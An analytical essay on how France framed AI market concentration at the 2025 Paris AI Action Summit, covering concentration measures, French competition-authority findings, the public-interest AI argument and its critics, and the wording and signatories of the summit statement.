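# How France framed market concentration at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

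## The Paris summit and what market concentration in AI means

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Heads of state and government met with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Two earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, had focused on safety. The French government kept safety on the programme but made it a much smaller part. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the programme had five themes: AI as a public service, its effects on work, its place in innovation and culture, how far people can trust it, and how countries should govern it together. The first of the ministry's three objectives was to give a wide range of users access to independent, safe and reliable AI.

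The French organisers argued that a few firms dominate AI. In response, they proposed public-interest AI, their term for AI data, models and tools built for broad social benefit and open to many users. President Emmanuel Macron made this argument, and Anne Bouverot was his special envoy for the summit. She holds a doctorate in AI and spent twenty years at the telecoms company Orange before running GSMA, the mobile operators' association. According to the World Economic Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, she and the economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the commission behind the report "AI: our ambition for France" in 2024. Martin Tisné was the envoy for public-interest AI and founded Current AI, the foundation launched at the summit to fund it.

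### How to measure concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of the sales or capacity in a market. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in per cent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40 per cent of the market accounts for more than half of the 3,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the two smallest of the four firms merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

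In the United States, a market is "highly concentrated" if the index is above 1,800. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above that threshold and raises it by more than 100 points. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. US agencies loosened it in 2010 and restored it in 2023, and the new head of the Federal Trade Commission kept it in February 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain*.

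The European Commission instead uses the index to identify mergers that probably need no close look. Under the existing tests, according to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission is unlikely to be concerned about a merger between competitors if it leaves the index below 1,000, between 1,000 and 2,000 with a rise of less than 250, or above 2,000 with a rise of less than 150. In April 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would keep the first two tests and change the third. The final text is expected by the end of the year.

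These rules are for judging mergers, so a market at 2,500 is not in itself illegal. The index's usefulness also depends on how well the market is defined, which is difficult for AI.

### The layers of the AI market

The "AI market" is a chain of at least five markets: chips, cloud computing, data, models, and distribution to users. A firm can be very large in one and absent from the next.

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), described Nvidia as the leading supplier of the graphics processors used to train models. Many developers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming those processors. Shortly before the summit, Max von Thun and Michelle Nie went further in *The Paris AI Action Summit*, a piece promoted by the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute. They wrote that Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC hold monopolies over the design and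 production of advanced AI chips. The claim about design is a bit strong, since Google and Amazon develop their own AI chips and AMD and Intel sell rival ones.

Better data exist for cloud computing, which most model developers rent because they cannot afford their own data centres. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 per cent of the world market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, while no other company had more than 4. The top three's combined share was 61 per cent, compared with 63 per cent a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and 61 per cent two years before that. Their share has barely changed while the market has more than doubled. Squaring and adding the published shares gives an index of roughly 1,360, well under the American threshold. But that index averages over all kinds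 of cloud service worldwide, and a French start-up that needs thousands of AI chips at once may have far fewer suppliers to choose from than it suggests.

No comparable figure exists for data. Developers take most training data from public web pages, which in principle anyone can collect. Firms that the Autorité de la concurrence consulted worried that public data would run short and that access to private collections would then determine who could compete. Google's parent, Alphabet, already owns YouTube, and Google agreed to pay about $60 million a year for data from the discussion site Reddit.

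Models and distribution are hard to separate, because the firms that train the leading models also run the best-known services built on them. The nearest thing to a market share comes from the Autorité de la concurrence's second AI opinion, *AI agents*, from July 2026. It covers software that plans and carries out tasks for a user, which chatbots such as ChatGPT have developed into, and gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a combined share of more than 84 per cent. The trade publication PPC Land traces the figure to global data for May 2026 from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The exact split hardly matters for the index, because even equal shares of 28 per cent, which would give the lowest possible result, have squares that add up to 2,352. The figure appears to reflect users more than revenue, so sales to businesses could look different.

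By the usual measure, AI agents are highly concentrated and cloud computing as a whole is not. But measuring each layer separately misses how often the same companies appear in several layers. Alphabet and Microsoft are active at every level, and Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in or formed partnerships with the developers that rent their computers. For this reason, the Autorité de la concurrence suggested that analysing whole ecosystems may sometimes be more useful than analysing single markets.

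### Concentration, abuse, political power and dependence

Complaints about "Big Tech dominance" run together at least four different things. Concentration is the first, and it is only a fact about shares.

European law lets a firm hold 90 per cent of a market if it got there with a better product, but forbids it from abusing its dominant position to shut others out, for example by refusing them an essential input or by tying one product to another. The abuse can also occur in a different market from the one the firm dominates. According to PPC Land, Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses in January 2026, and in June the European Commission ordered it to let them back in while an investigation continued. Meta, which is not one of the three firms that lead in AI agents, drew its leverage from messaging.

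Concentrated political power is a separate problem. Von Thun and Nie complained that governments let the companies help write the rules, and one of their examples was the French "our ambition" report, whose commission Bouverot had co-chaired. A low concentration index would not protect against this, because industries of many small firms also lobby very effectively.

The fourth is dependence on foreign suppliers, or a lack of technological sovereignty (a country's ability to use and develop a technology without relying on them). If ten American firms had equal shares of the French market, the index would be only 1,000, but France would still depend entirely on the United States.

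Suppose every French firm buys its AI model from one American supplier, and then they all switch to Mistral, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known model developer. Dependence at the model layer falls, but concentration within France does not change, because the index stays at 10,000. It would fall only if Mistral won part of the market and left the rest to others. If the firms had started with three American suppliers of equal size, switching to Mistral would raise the index from about 3,333 to 10,000, and France would become more sovereign but less competitive. Worldwide, the switch would probably lower concentration slightly, since the leaders would lose some customers. The switch does not settle the other two problems either. A dominant Mistral could abuse its position like any other company, and a national champion might well get a hearing in Paris more easily than a Californian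 company does.

Even the gain in sovereignty is smaller than it looks. Before the summit, the AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* examined a sample of European AI companies and found that some avoided the big American clouds by combining public computers with smaller commercial providers, but most of the computing clusters they used still ran on Nvidia chips. As the companies grew, they needed the American platforms to reach customers, and Mistral had signed a partnership with Microsoft. A French buyer who switched to Mistral might still have been paying American suppliers indirectly.

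### What a government can do

Governments have roughly four kinds of tool, and they do not all work on the same problem.

Competition enforcement is action by public authorities against mergers, agreements or conduct that restrict competition. It is suited to dealing with abuse and takeovers, but it does little about a firm that simply grows. It is also slow. Teresa Ribera, the European competition commissioner, said when she acted against Meta that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

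Rules on access and interoperability apply before anyone has proved harm. The EU's Digital Markets Act puts standing obligations on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and the EU Data Act and a French law of May 2024 restrict some of the practices that tie customers to one cloud provider. These rules make it easier for rivals to enter the market and for customers to switch providers, but they do not create new rivals.

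Public provision means that the state offers the scarce input itself. France has a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, which researchers can use for free if they publish their work. A team from the engineering school CentraleSupélec trained a language model called CroissantLLM on it. The projects announced in Paris are mostly either public provision or the last category, subsidies for rivals. The European Commission's 3-billion-euro package for AI start-ups and smaller firms is one such subsidy. The AI Now Institute warned that without a clear public purpose, such money could end up mainly with the incumbents. This could happen because a subsidised start-up spends much of its budget on chips and cloud services.

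Two proposals that might reduce dependence could also raise concentration inside Europe. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi proposed that leading European AI companies and industrial champions should cooperate with some protection from antitrust enforcement. Reed Smith reads the Commission's draft merger guidelines as markedly friendlier to mergers that create "European champions".

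### What the French competition authority found

The French government already had advice on market concentration before the summit. In June 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, had published an opinion on generative AI. The authority thought it too early to define the relevant markets or say who had market power in them, but it concluded that the large digital companies' access to chips, data and skilled staff, together with their presence at several layers of the industry, created "the conditions for strong concentration". Training a model has a large upfront cost, so a firm that can spread it over hundreds of millions of existing users starts ahead. The authority also listed practices that it considered risks, without finding that anyone had broken the law. Cloud providers were offering start-ups unusually large credits that could lock them in. Microsoft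 had hired most of the 70 staff of the start-up Inflection. Large companies were buying minority stakes in model developers on terms that outsiders could not see. Buying such a stake may need clearance in advance if it gives the investor effective control and the deal is big enough to pass the notification thresholds. Under certain conditions authorities can also examine deals below the thresholds, and they can act afterwards under the rules on cartels and abuse of dominance.

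One passage bears directly on the French hopes for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The authority accepted that publishing the parameters helps competition among firms that adapt or run models. Publishing them does little or nothing for a firm that wants to train its own large model, because that firm would also need the code and the data, which most developers of open models don't release.

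Most of the authority's recommendations needed no new law. It wanted companies to be able to pay for access to public supercomputers, and it asked for more transparency about minority investments. It also asked the European Commission to look at the cloud marketplaces where developers sell access to their models, and to consider designating the marketplaces' owners as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act.

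In December 2025 the authority published a study of AI's energy use, from which a legal briefing on Mondaq concluded that access to energy has become a factor in competition between AI providers. In January 2026 the authority opened the inquiry that led to its July opinion on agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority announced inquiry into competitive functioning of conversational agent sector*, the authority said it did so because the number of French users had grown by more than 60 per cent in 2024 while the market was concentrating around a few operators.

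In its July opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence found that starting an AI agent business is now fairly easy, because a newcomer can build on someone else's model, including an open one, but that growing the business is hard. Google can put its assistant into Android phones and Microsoft can put one into Office, while a newcomer has to win users one at a time and pay for computing each time they make a request. Those running costs now far exceed the cost of training. According to PPC Land, respondents to the inquiry repeatedly named Mistral as the only sizeable European alternative, and one pointed out that it lacks the capital and infrastructure of its American competitors.

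This opinion is also advisory and contains no accusations. One of its six recommendations, which the Autorité de la concurrence had already made two years earlier, is that the Commission consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's investigations into cloud services were still ongoing in July 2026.

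## Macron's and Bouverot's case for public-interest AI, and the objections to it

The clearest single statement of the French case is an opinion piece by Bouverot (2025), *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, which Project Syndicate released on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. Macron's speeches and the organisers' press kit fill in some of the gaps. Put together, the argument has four premises:

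1. A handful of technology companies may end up leading the AI revolution alone.
2. People and countries everywhere want to help make AI, and not only to buy it.
3. Shared data, open models and smaller models would let many more of them do so.
4. Building up French and European AI serves the same end.

The claim about French and European AI does not follow from the rest, and most of the difficulties start there.

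### A handful of tech giants

Bouverot wrote that the direction of AI matters to everyone who does not want a revolution "led entirely by a handful of tech giants". She also counted "concentrations of power" among the public's worries. She gave no market shares and did not say which AI markets she meant.

In an unsigned chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* on the summit's aims, the organisers wrote explicitly of "excessive concentration" in the AI market and tied it to a growing digital divide. They also listed "fighting market concentration" among the concerns that world leaders should be able to discuss, alongside intellectual property and access to data. In the chapter on public-interest AI, they added that progress in the hands of a "small circle of private actors" endangered the sovereignty of countries with no leverage over the technology.

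The diagnosis of market concentration was official, but neither Macron nor Bouverot mentioned it in the texts they signed at the front of the press kit. Macron wrote about sovereignty, strategic independence and support for French talent and businesses, while Bouverot wrote about inclusion and access.

Few critics disputed that market concentration in AI was a problem, but there was disagreement over what to do about it. Most of the attendees who spoke to the trade publication Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* called market concentration the defining issue in AI. Philippe Huberdeau, a French official, told The Innovator for *Key Takeaways* that many governments at the summit worried about power ending up with a few AI companies.

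### Makers and customers

Bouverot's evidence that people want to make AI came from her travels and from the consultations before the summit. She found that people in Africa and Asia, and also in the United States, wanted to be "real players". According to the press kit, more than 700 people took part in the summit's working groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil-society organisations. This is weak evidence about the public, because people who answer a consultation on AI policy probably want a say in it, but it is better evidence about governments. The organisers counted only seven countries, including France, that take part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 that take part in none.

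Macron came closest to this premise on 11 February, in his address to the heads of state and government. He rejected "any subjugation" and asked for "just and open access" to AI for the whole planet, as The Express Tribune reported in *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). But access is less than Bouverot was asking for, since a country can have cheap and reliable access to somebody else's model and still be a customer.

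Kak and Myers West, the co-directors of the AI Now Institute, attended the summit as delegates and issued a statement during it, objecting that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race elsewhere, behind closed doors. If so, attending the summit gave a country little influence over what companies build. France's best reply is probably its choice of India as co-chair. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that India had brought hundreds of millions of people into the formal economy largely with open-source technology, and that Macron was smart to invite it. India could at least act on what it heard in Paris, unlike many of the 119 absent countries.

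### Shared data, open models and smaller models

Bouverot proposed an "AI commons" in which a new foundation would make valuable training data more accessible while protecting privacy, and governments would encourage open models that need less computing power. Start-ups, researchers and non-profits could build on these resources without paying for everything themselves.

The cost of entry is high. Two days before her article appeared, Bouverot spoke at a hearing of the French parliament's foreign affairs committee with Benoît Tabaka, the head of public policy at Google France. According to the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Tabaka said that a company needs to raise tens or even hundreds of millions of euros to develop AI models, particularly to pay for computing.

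Bouverot told the deputies that France wanted a "third way", different from the American and Chinese approaches, with open and smaller models for specific uses. Her main example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable open model had surprised the industry in January. She said DeepSeek showed that open source gives newcomers a more competitive, agile and economical route.

DeepSeek alone is too little evidence for the argument, and two other participants qualified the example. Tabaka said that DeepSeek's reported costs were probably too low. Julien Nocetti, a Foreign Ministry adviser speaking for himself, said that the model was not purely open source because the company had not published all its data. DeepSeek is also a slightly odd example of shared resources helping a newcomer, since it is best known for giving its own model away, which mainly helps later entrants.

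Bouverot also predicted that competition would not depend on models alone. There would probably be many models, most of them open, and what would matter was their use in fields such as health and industry. So far this seems half right. Open models are plentiful, but three American developers still had more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the French competition authority's July opinion. We can infer little from that figure about the specialised tools for hospitals or factories that she had in mind.

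Critics attacked this premise before, during and after the summit. In January 2025 von Thun and Nie predicted that the summit would fail to deliver its public goods unless it tackled Big Tech's growing dominance. Kak and Myers West supported the French effort to build an open ecosystem, but worried that it would fail without an equally strong commitment to exposing the distortions in a market they called "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". They argued that these companies are best placed to take the value others create because they control both the infrastructure and the routes to customers. The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2025) wrote that unless policymakers stepped in, "already dominant monopolists" would extend the harmful business models of the past decade.

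After the summit, Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab, wrote that many "public interest" projects amount to giving the public more AI or supplying companies' models with better data. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more hopeful. He told Computer Weekly that large companies have every right to use open projects for their own purposes, but that giving other organisations something those companies already have can make competition more equal.

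Strait's distinction seems to me the central point. If a foundation publishes a collection of text much like the ones Google and OpenAI already own, newcomers gain a lot and the leaders gain almost nothing, so the gap narrows. If it instead publishes medical records that nobody has used before, everyone gains, and the companies with the most computing power may well gain the most. The French organisers left room for a solution. Their press kit describes a platform with open or controlled access, depending on the resource, and controlled access would let a dataset's owner decide who trains on it. It is unclear whether a large company that had helped pay for the platform would be turned away.

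The French could reply to the demand for action against dominant firms that a summit cannot enforce competition law, and that France was pursuing the matter where such power exists. According to the OECD, French authorities proposed several changes to the Digital Markets Act in September 2025, and France and Germany jointly called for fairer and more contestable markets at a European summit that November. This reply is reasonable as an account of French policy as a whole, but the proposals came seven months after the Paris summit, which Macron and many of the companies concerned attended.

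### From spreading power to building champions

In her article, Bouverot presented French and European AI as part of the same project and argued that Europe should simplify its rules, invest in shared solutions and not "allow others to decide for us". She told the deputies more bluntly that the goal was to develop French solutions and then European ones, help existing companies grow, and get French businesses and public bodies to use them. In their press kit, the organisers said they hoped Europe would produce "tomorrow's international artificial intelligence champions". On 6 February, the government's Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle published its own plan, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), which presented Mistral, then worth 6 billion euros, as one of several French companies that rival the largest in the world.

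The organisers and Macron meant different things by "independent". The organisers, writing about concentration, wanted users everywhere to have AI that did not come from the same few companies, while Macron meant the independence of France and Europe. A national champion provides the independence Macron wanted, but it might do little for users who want a choice of suppliers.

The shift is complete in Macron's *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the speech that closed the summit's first day on 10 February, in which he did not mention concentration. He celebrated 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI and said it was a pleasure to have "the great US players" in the room. He offered investors trained engineers, 35 sites for data centres and plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity, which he summed up as "plug,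 baby, plug". After announcing an agreement between the carmakers Peugeot and Citroën and Mistral, he urged European companies to buy European, adding that Americans, Chinese and Indians also prefer a good product made at home.

Macron was speaking to investors and entrepreneurs, and he said he would discuss regulation and the public interest with other leaders the next day. On 11 February he did talk about subjugation, access and trust, but his order of priorities changed less than his tone. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*, he drew three messages from the summit and put innovation and rapid acceleration first, ahead of trust and international governance.

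The two aims are compatible up to a point, since any customers Mistral wins from the American leaders advance both. The French could also argue that without some European companies large enough to survive, nobody would have an alternative to the American ones, and that hundreds of tiny start-ups would do little to offset the power of the American companies.

Public computing power that any start-up can use adds competitors, but steering every French company and ministry towards Mistral would only replace one dominant supplier with another. A national champion also gains political influence. According to *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* in the French newsletter cafetech, France at first favoured regulating AI and then fiercely opposed parts of the EU's AI Act, repeating the reservations of Mistral and its lobbyist Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

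The two French aims diverge again outside Europe. A Kenyan hospital that rents a model from Mistral depends on its supplier just as much as one that rents from OpenAI. Open models reduce this dependence, because the hospital can download one and run it on its own computers. A European champion that published its best models would serve both aims much better than one that kept them closed. Macron did not make open publication a condition when he asked Europeans to buy European.

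### Who is behind the 109 billion euros

Most of the money Macron announced was foreign. Cafetech attributed 50 billion euros to the United Arab Emirates, in particular the investment fund MGX, and 20 billion to the Canadian investor Brookfield, together 64 per cent of the total. MGX was already an investor in Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar American data-centre project led by OpenAI and the Japanese company SoftBank, so France's largest backer was also backing the leading American developer.

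Macron called the sum "at the right scale" next to recent American announcements, and his office compared it with Stargate relative to the size of each economy. On that measure, the French sum would be about twice as large, since the American economy is roughly nine times the size of the French one. Cafetech objected that Stargate is a single project, while the French total is a collection of separate announcements that the government added up to reach an impressive number.

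The foreign money drew criticism in France. The deputy Aurélien Lopez-Liguori accused Macron of begging Emiratis and Canadians for money at the Grand Palais, the summit's venue. His accusation appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Souveraineté en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, a record of questions to the government.

Macron answered a year later in India, where he said of the Emirati investment, "This is not dependency." He called it "intelligent convergence" between governments, large companies and start-ups. His argument has some merit, because a data centre in France is subject to French law wherever its owner is based, and Emirati and Canadian companies do not dominate AI. But market concentration depends less on who owns the data centre than on who rents its computers. The investment helps Mistral and other European developers to compete if they are the ones renting, but if Microsoft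 or OpenAI rents the computers, France will have supplied land and electricity to companies that already lead the market.

The French organisers seem to have seen no conflict here. In their press kit, they cited the French research laboratories of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft as proof that France was a world leader in AI. They also counted two versions of Meta's Llama among the models developed in France.

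### Did promotion displace the public interest?

By the summit's last day, some observers had concluded that the public interest had lost out. Cafetech described the event as a vast promotional campaign for France, much like Choose France, Macron's annual gathering for foreign investors. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott called competition the new "North Star" of AI policy.

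Scott used "competition" to mean economic growth and rivalry between countries, which is almost the opposite of what a competition authority means by it. A government that wants its country to outcompete others has a reason to allow mergers between its strongest companies that it would have a reason to stop if it wanted more competition between companies.

The following week Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, similarly argued in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the summit could have produced an alternative to Big Tech's belief that bigger is better, but that the leaders had missed the chance and were copying the United States. They did welcome Current AI. Birhane's AI Accountability Lab saw progress in the range of subjects and participants, but complained in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest* that the summit had overlooked market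 concentration and corporate power.

The organisers included market concentration in the press kit, and the participating governments included it in the summit statement, so "overlooked" goes too far. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that she knew of no other big AI gathering where people could criticise concentration so sharply, but she was talking about the fringe events, where conversation was freer than in the main hall.

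The French had been open about the promotion. Business France, the state agency that seeks foreign investors, had advertised the summit as a chance to highlight "historic levels" of investment. Bouverot had written that France would use the summit to showcase its companies and announce new money. The organisers had planned for both promotion and the summit's original purpose from the start, so the complaint that promotion was a later addition that displaced this purpose is a bit off. The fairer complaint is that promotion took up too much of the summit, and Macron's speech of 10 February supports it.

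Some participants were pleased. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) found the discussions of how to make AI more socially beneficial "like a breath of fresh air". Bracken thought people would remember Paris as the moment when AI became a public asset and stopped looking like an extension of monopolistic suppliers. His prediction is the best case for the French approach, because what governments regard as normal affects what they later fund and regulate, but it depends on people remembering that part of the summit. A 2026 opinion piece in the Irish Examiner, *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, recalled that the media had focused on investment from Big Tech rather than on projects such as Current AI. That description of the investment was itself inaccurate, since the two largest known investors were MGX and Brookfield, which are not Big Tech companies.

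### Macron in Delhi, February 2026

Macron spoke at the next summit, in India, on 19 February 2026. With many big tech representatives in the room, he said that "big tech got even bigger" in the year since Paris. He also made Bouverot's point about makers and customers more forcefully than she had. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he said that no country has to accept being a mere outlet for foreign AI models and a source of personal data for the companies that sell them.

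He still saw independence as the remedy. He praised Mistral, by then worth 12 billion euros, twice the value given in the government's plan a year earlier, and said that it was building a European AI cloud. He asked for targeted funding, rules against abuse, strong partnerships and practical projects to make AI more accessible and sustainable. Some said that nobody could join the race without 400 billion dollars. He replied that money mattered, but that results and real value for the population mattered more.

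Macron had a better answer for countries outside Europe than he had in Paris. India had chosen small models that run on a smartphone, and had given its start-ups cheap access to 38,000 AI chips. Europe had chosen large models. "Both chose independence, and both were right," he said. An alliance of countries that each build their own models would spread power more widely than a single European champion. It is less clear what a country with neither India's engineers nor Europe's money would bring to such an alliance. Macron said that Africa deserved the best digital tools, and promised to make AI a key theme of a summit with Kenya in Nairobi that May.

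## What the summit statement says about market concentration

The governments in Paris issued their joint statement on 11 February 2025. In the final English text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), they affirmed six main priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. They mentioned market concentration once, in the third priority, which is to help AI innovation flourish by creating the right conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development".

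The statement presents market concentration as a problem for innovation. In their press kit, the organisers had linked it to the digital divide between countries, but the statement lists digital divides separately, under its first priority. The statement's wording is also softer. The organisers had written of "fighting" "excessive" concentration, while the statement refers to "avoiding" market concentration, which suggests that it has not happened yet.

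### The missing comma

The sensible reading is that governments will drive industrial recovery by creating good conditions for AI and avoiding market concentration. But the English text has no comma after "concentration", so "driving industrial recovery" attaches most easily to the words just before it. The text can then mean that market concentration drives industrial recovery and governments want to avoid it anyway, which is close to the opposite of what France wanted.

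The official French version, the *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) from the Élysée (the French president's office), removes the ambiguity. It has a comma followed by "soutenant ainsi le redressement industriel et le développement" ("thereby supporting industrial recovery and development"), and "ainsi" makes recovery the result of what governments do. The Élysée marked this version as a translation from English, so it is evidence of how the hosts understood the sentence, not a second original. An unofficial copy, Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a comma in the same place.

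Even on the sensible reading, the clause can support opposite positions on the same merger, because it makes industrial recovery the reason for avoiding concentration. If two European AI companies planned to merge, a competition authority could cite the clause against the deal, while a minister who wanted a European champion could cite it in favour, arguing that the new company would revive European industry and take customers from the American leaders.

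### The drafts

Competition was a minor item in the early plans. In a November 2024 note to other EU governments, France listed "preserving competition on the value chain" as a subject for discussion, and put competition in the AI ecosystem among the "more prospective" topics, next to military AI. The three main deliverables it proposed were a platform to help countries build AI capacity, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance, none of which was about competition.

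EU governments discussed drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The concentration clause had its final wording by 30 January. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduced the full draft of that date, which was also missing the comma. After governments had commented, the European Commission sent the Council a revised text on 4 February. The clause is word for word the same in the version circulated on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

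Other passages did change, such as the one on AI governance. In the 7 February text, the governments had "worked towards a mapping" of existing areas of AI governance, while in the final text they only took note of discussions in international forums. The January draft already had the final wording, so the negotiators either changed it and changed it back or were working from two versions at once. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the summit's ambitions were shrinking again on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance.

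No government seems to have objected to the concentration clause in those last two weeks, and nobody corrected its grammar. The most likely explanation is that the clause imposed no obligations. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the EU member states approved the statement on 6 February. Italy attached the only reservation, saying it wanted more details about the planned public-interest AI platform before deciding whether to join.

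### What the clause commits anyone to

The clause commits its signatories to very little. The Commission had told the Council in advance that any summit statement would be a "non-binding instrument". The clause doesn't define market concentration, set a threshold for it or specify which AI market the governments had in mind. It names no company, gives no task to a competition authority and sets no deadline. The text therefore couldn't settle a dispute between a signatory who cited cloud computing to argue that the world has avoided concentration and one who cited AI agents to argue that it has not.

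Elsewhere, France made much more specific proposals, whose adoption can be checked. On the day the summit opened, MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025) reported on a draft paper in which France, Germany and the Netherlands asked for tougher EU competition rules. They wanted the Digital Markets Act to cover AI and cloud services, a supervisory fee for gatekeepers, and closer scrutiny of AI partnerships and mergers.

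The comparison is a little unfair because a summit, unlike the EU, has no law to amend. But the governments in Paris did take modest steps on other subjects. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They didn't ask for similar monitoring of market shares, though it would have cost little and bound nobody.

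Of the three actions listed under the priorities, only the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator bears on concentration; the other two are about energy and jobs. The platform's founding members were France, India, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco and Chile. They planned to support digital public goods (openly licensed software, data or models that anyone can use and adapt), as well as training and technical help with data, model development, computing power, auditing and finance. The Future Society's director, Nick Moës, told Transformer that the platform was "promising".

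The founders said they wanted to make existing projects less fragmented and to narrow digital divides. Any effect on concentration would be indirect. Cheaper data and computing power make it easier for new developers to start, and some of them may eventually take customers from the leaders. Reducing fragmentation could help, because a start-up can do little with a dozen small public datasets in incompatible formats. How much it helps depends on the budget, which the statement does not give.

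In the first paragraph, the governments also said their solutions would focus on open models, "in compliance with countries frameworks". In the second, they stressed "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem". Together with the clause on concentration, these passages amount to a short version of Bouverot's argument for open models.

The governments did not make that connection, and both passages are loosely worded. The condition about national frameworks leaves each government free to restrict open models. "Diversity" could mean many suppliers, but the next sentence is about including different groups and helping developing countries, so the drafters may have been thinking of who takes part in AI policy. An ecosystem could be diverse in that sense even if one American company supplied the whole market, as long as it served many countries in all their languages and had advisers from each.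 Open parameters also do little for a company that wants to train its own large model, as the French competition authority had noted in 2024.

### Who signed and who did not

The final list of signatories has 58 states, including China, India, Japan, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée told Reuters that more countries might join in the hours after the event, which probably explains why early counts differ. An earlier list, which Digital Watch also reproduced, had 73 entries, but it counted Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. It included organisations such as the OECD and the European consumer group BEUC. The only company on it was Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Mistral and the companies that lead the AI market were not on it.

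The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. The US government gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, looked at the January draft and told Transformer that signing something similar would not be in the new US administration's interests.

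Britain agreed with much of the statement but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and not enough on the harder questions of national security, a government spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. When asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said he was not aware of the US position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

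None of these people linked either refusal to market concentration. The American absence still matters for the clause because the United States is home to Nvidia, the three largest cloud providers and the three leading developers of AI agents. American authorities have powers over these companies that no signatory has. The EU, for example, can act on what the companies do in Europe, but it can't break up Google's American business.

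### Vance's argument about incumbents

JD Vance, the American vice-president, partly shared the French diagnosis of dominant companies in his speech to the leaders. In a passage quoted in an eTrade for all commentary on the summit, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He also promised to keep Big Tech and "little tech" on a level playing field, according to The Daily Signal.

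The argument rests on fixed costs. If a safety rule costs every developer 5 million euros a year, Google will hardly notice, but a start-up with 20 employees may have to close. This is a good argument against costly rules that apply to everybody, but a much weaker one against the Digital Markets Act, whose obligations fall only on the largest platforms. It isn't an argument against public computing power or open datasets.

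Vance also objected to dependence on only some foreign suppliers, while the French worried about dependence on foreign suppliers in general. He wanted the most powerful AI systems to be built in the United States with American chips, and American technology to remain the world's "gold standard". In a passage quoted by DW, he warned that partnering with authoritarian countries means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that can seize its information infrastructure.

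### A new bloc or a list of platitudes

The Innovator read the statement most ambitiously. It reported that Europe and much of the rest of the world had formed a new AI bloc built around open source, and it listed "avoiding market concentration" among the commitments of the signatories, who represented about half of the world's population. The eTrade for all commentary also found an "explicit and strong call" against concentration, and concluded that the AI giants should not be particularly pleased.

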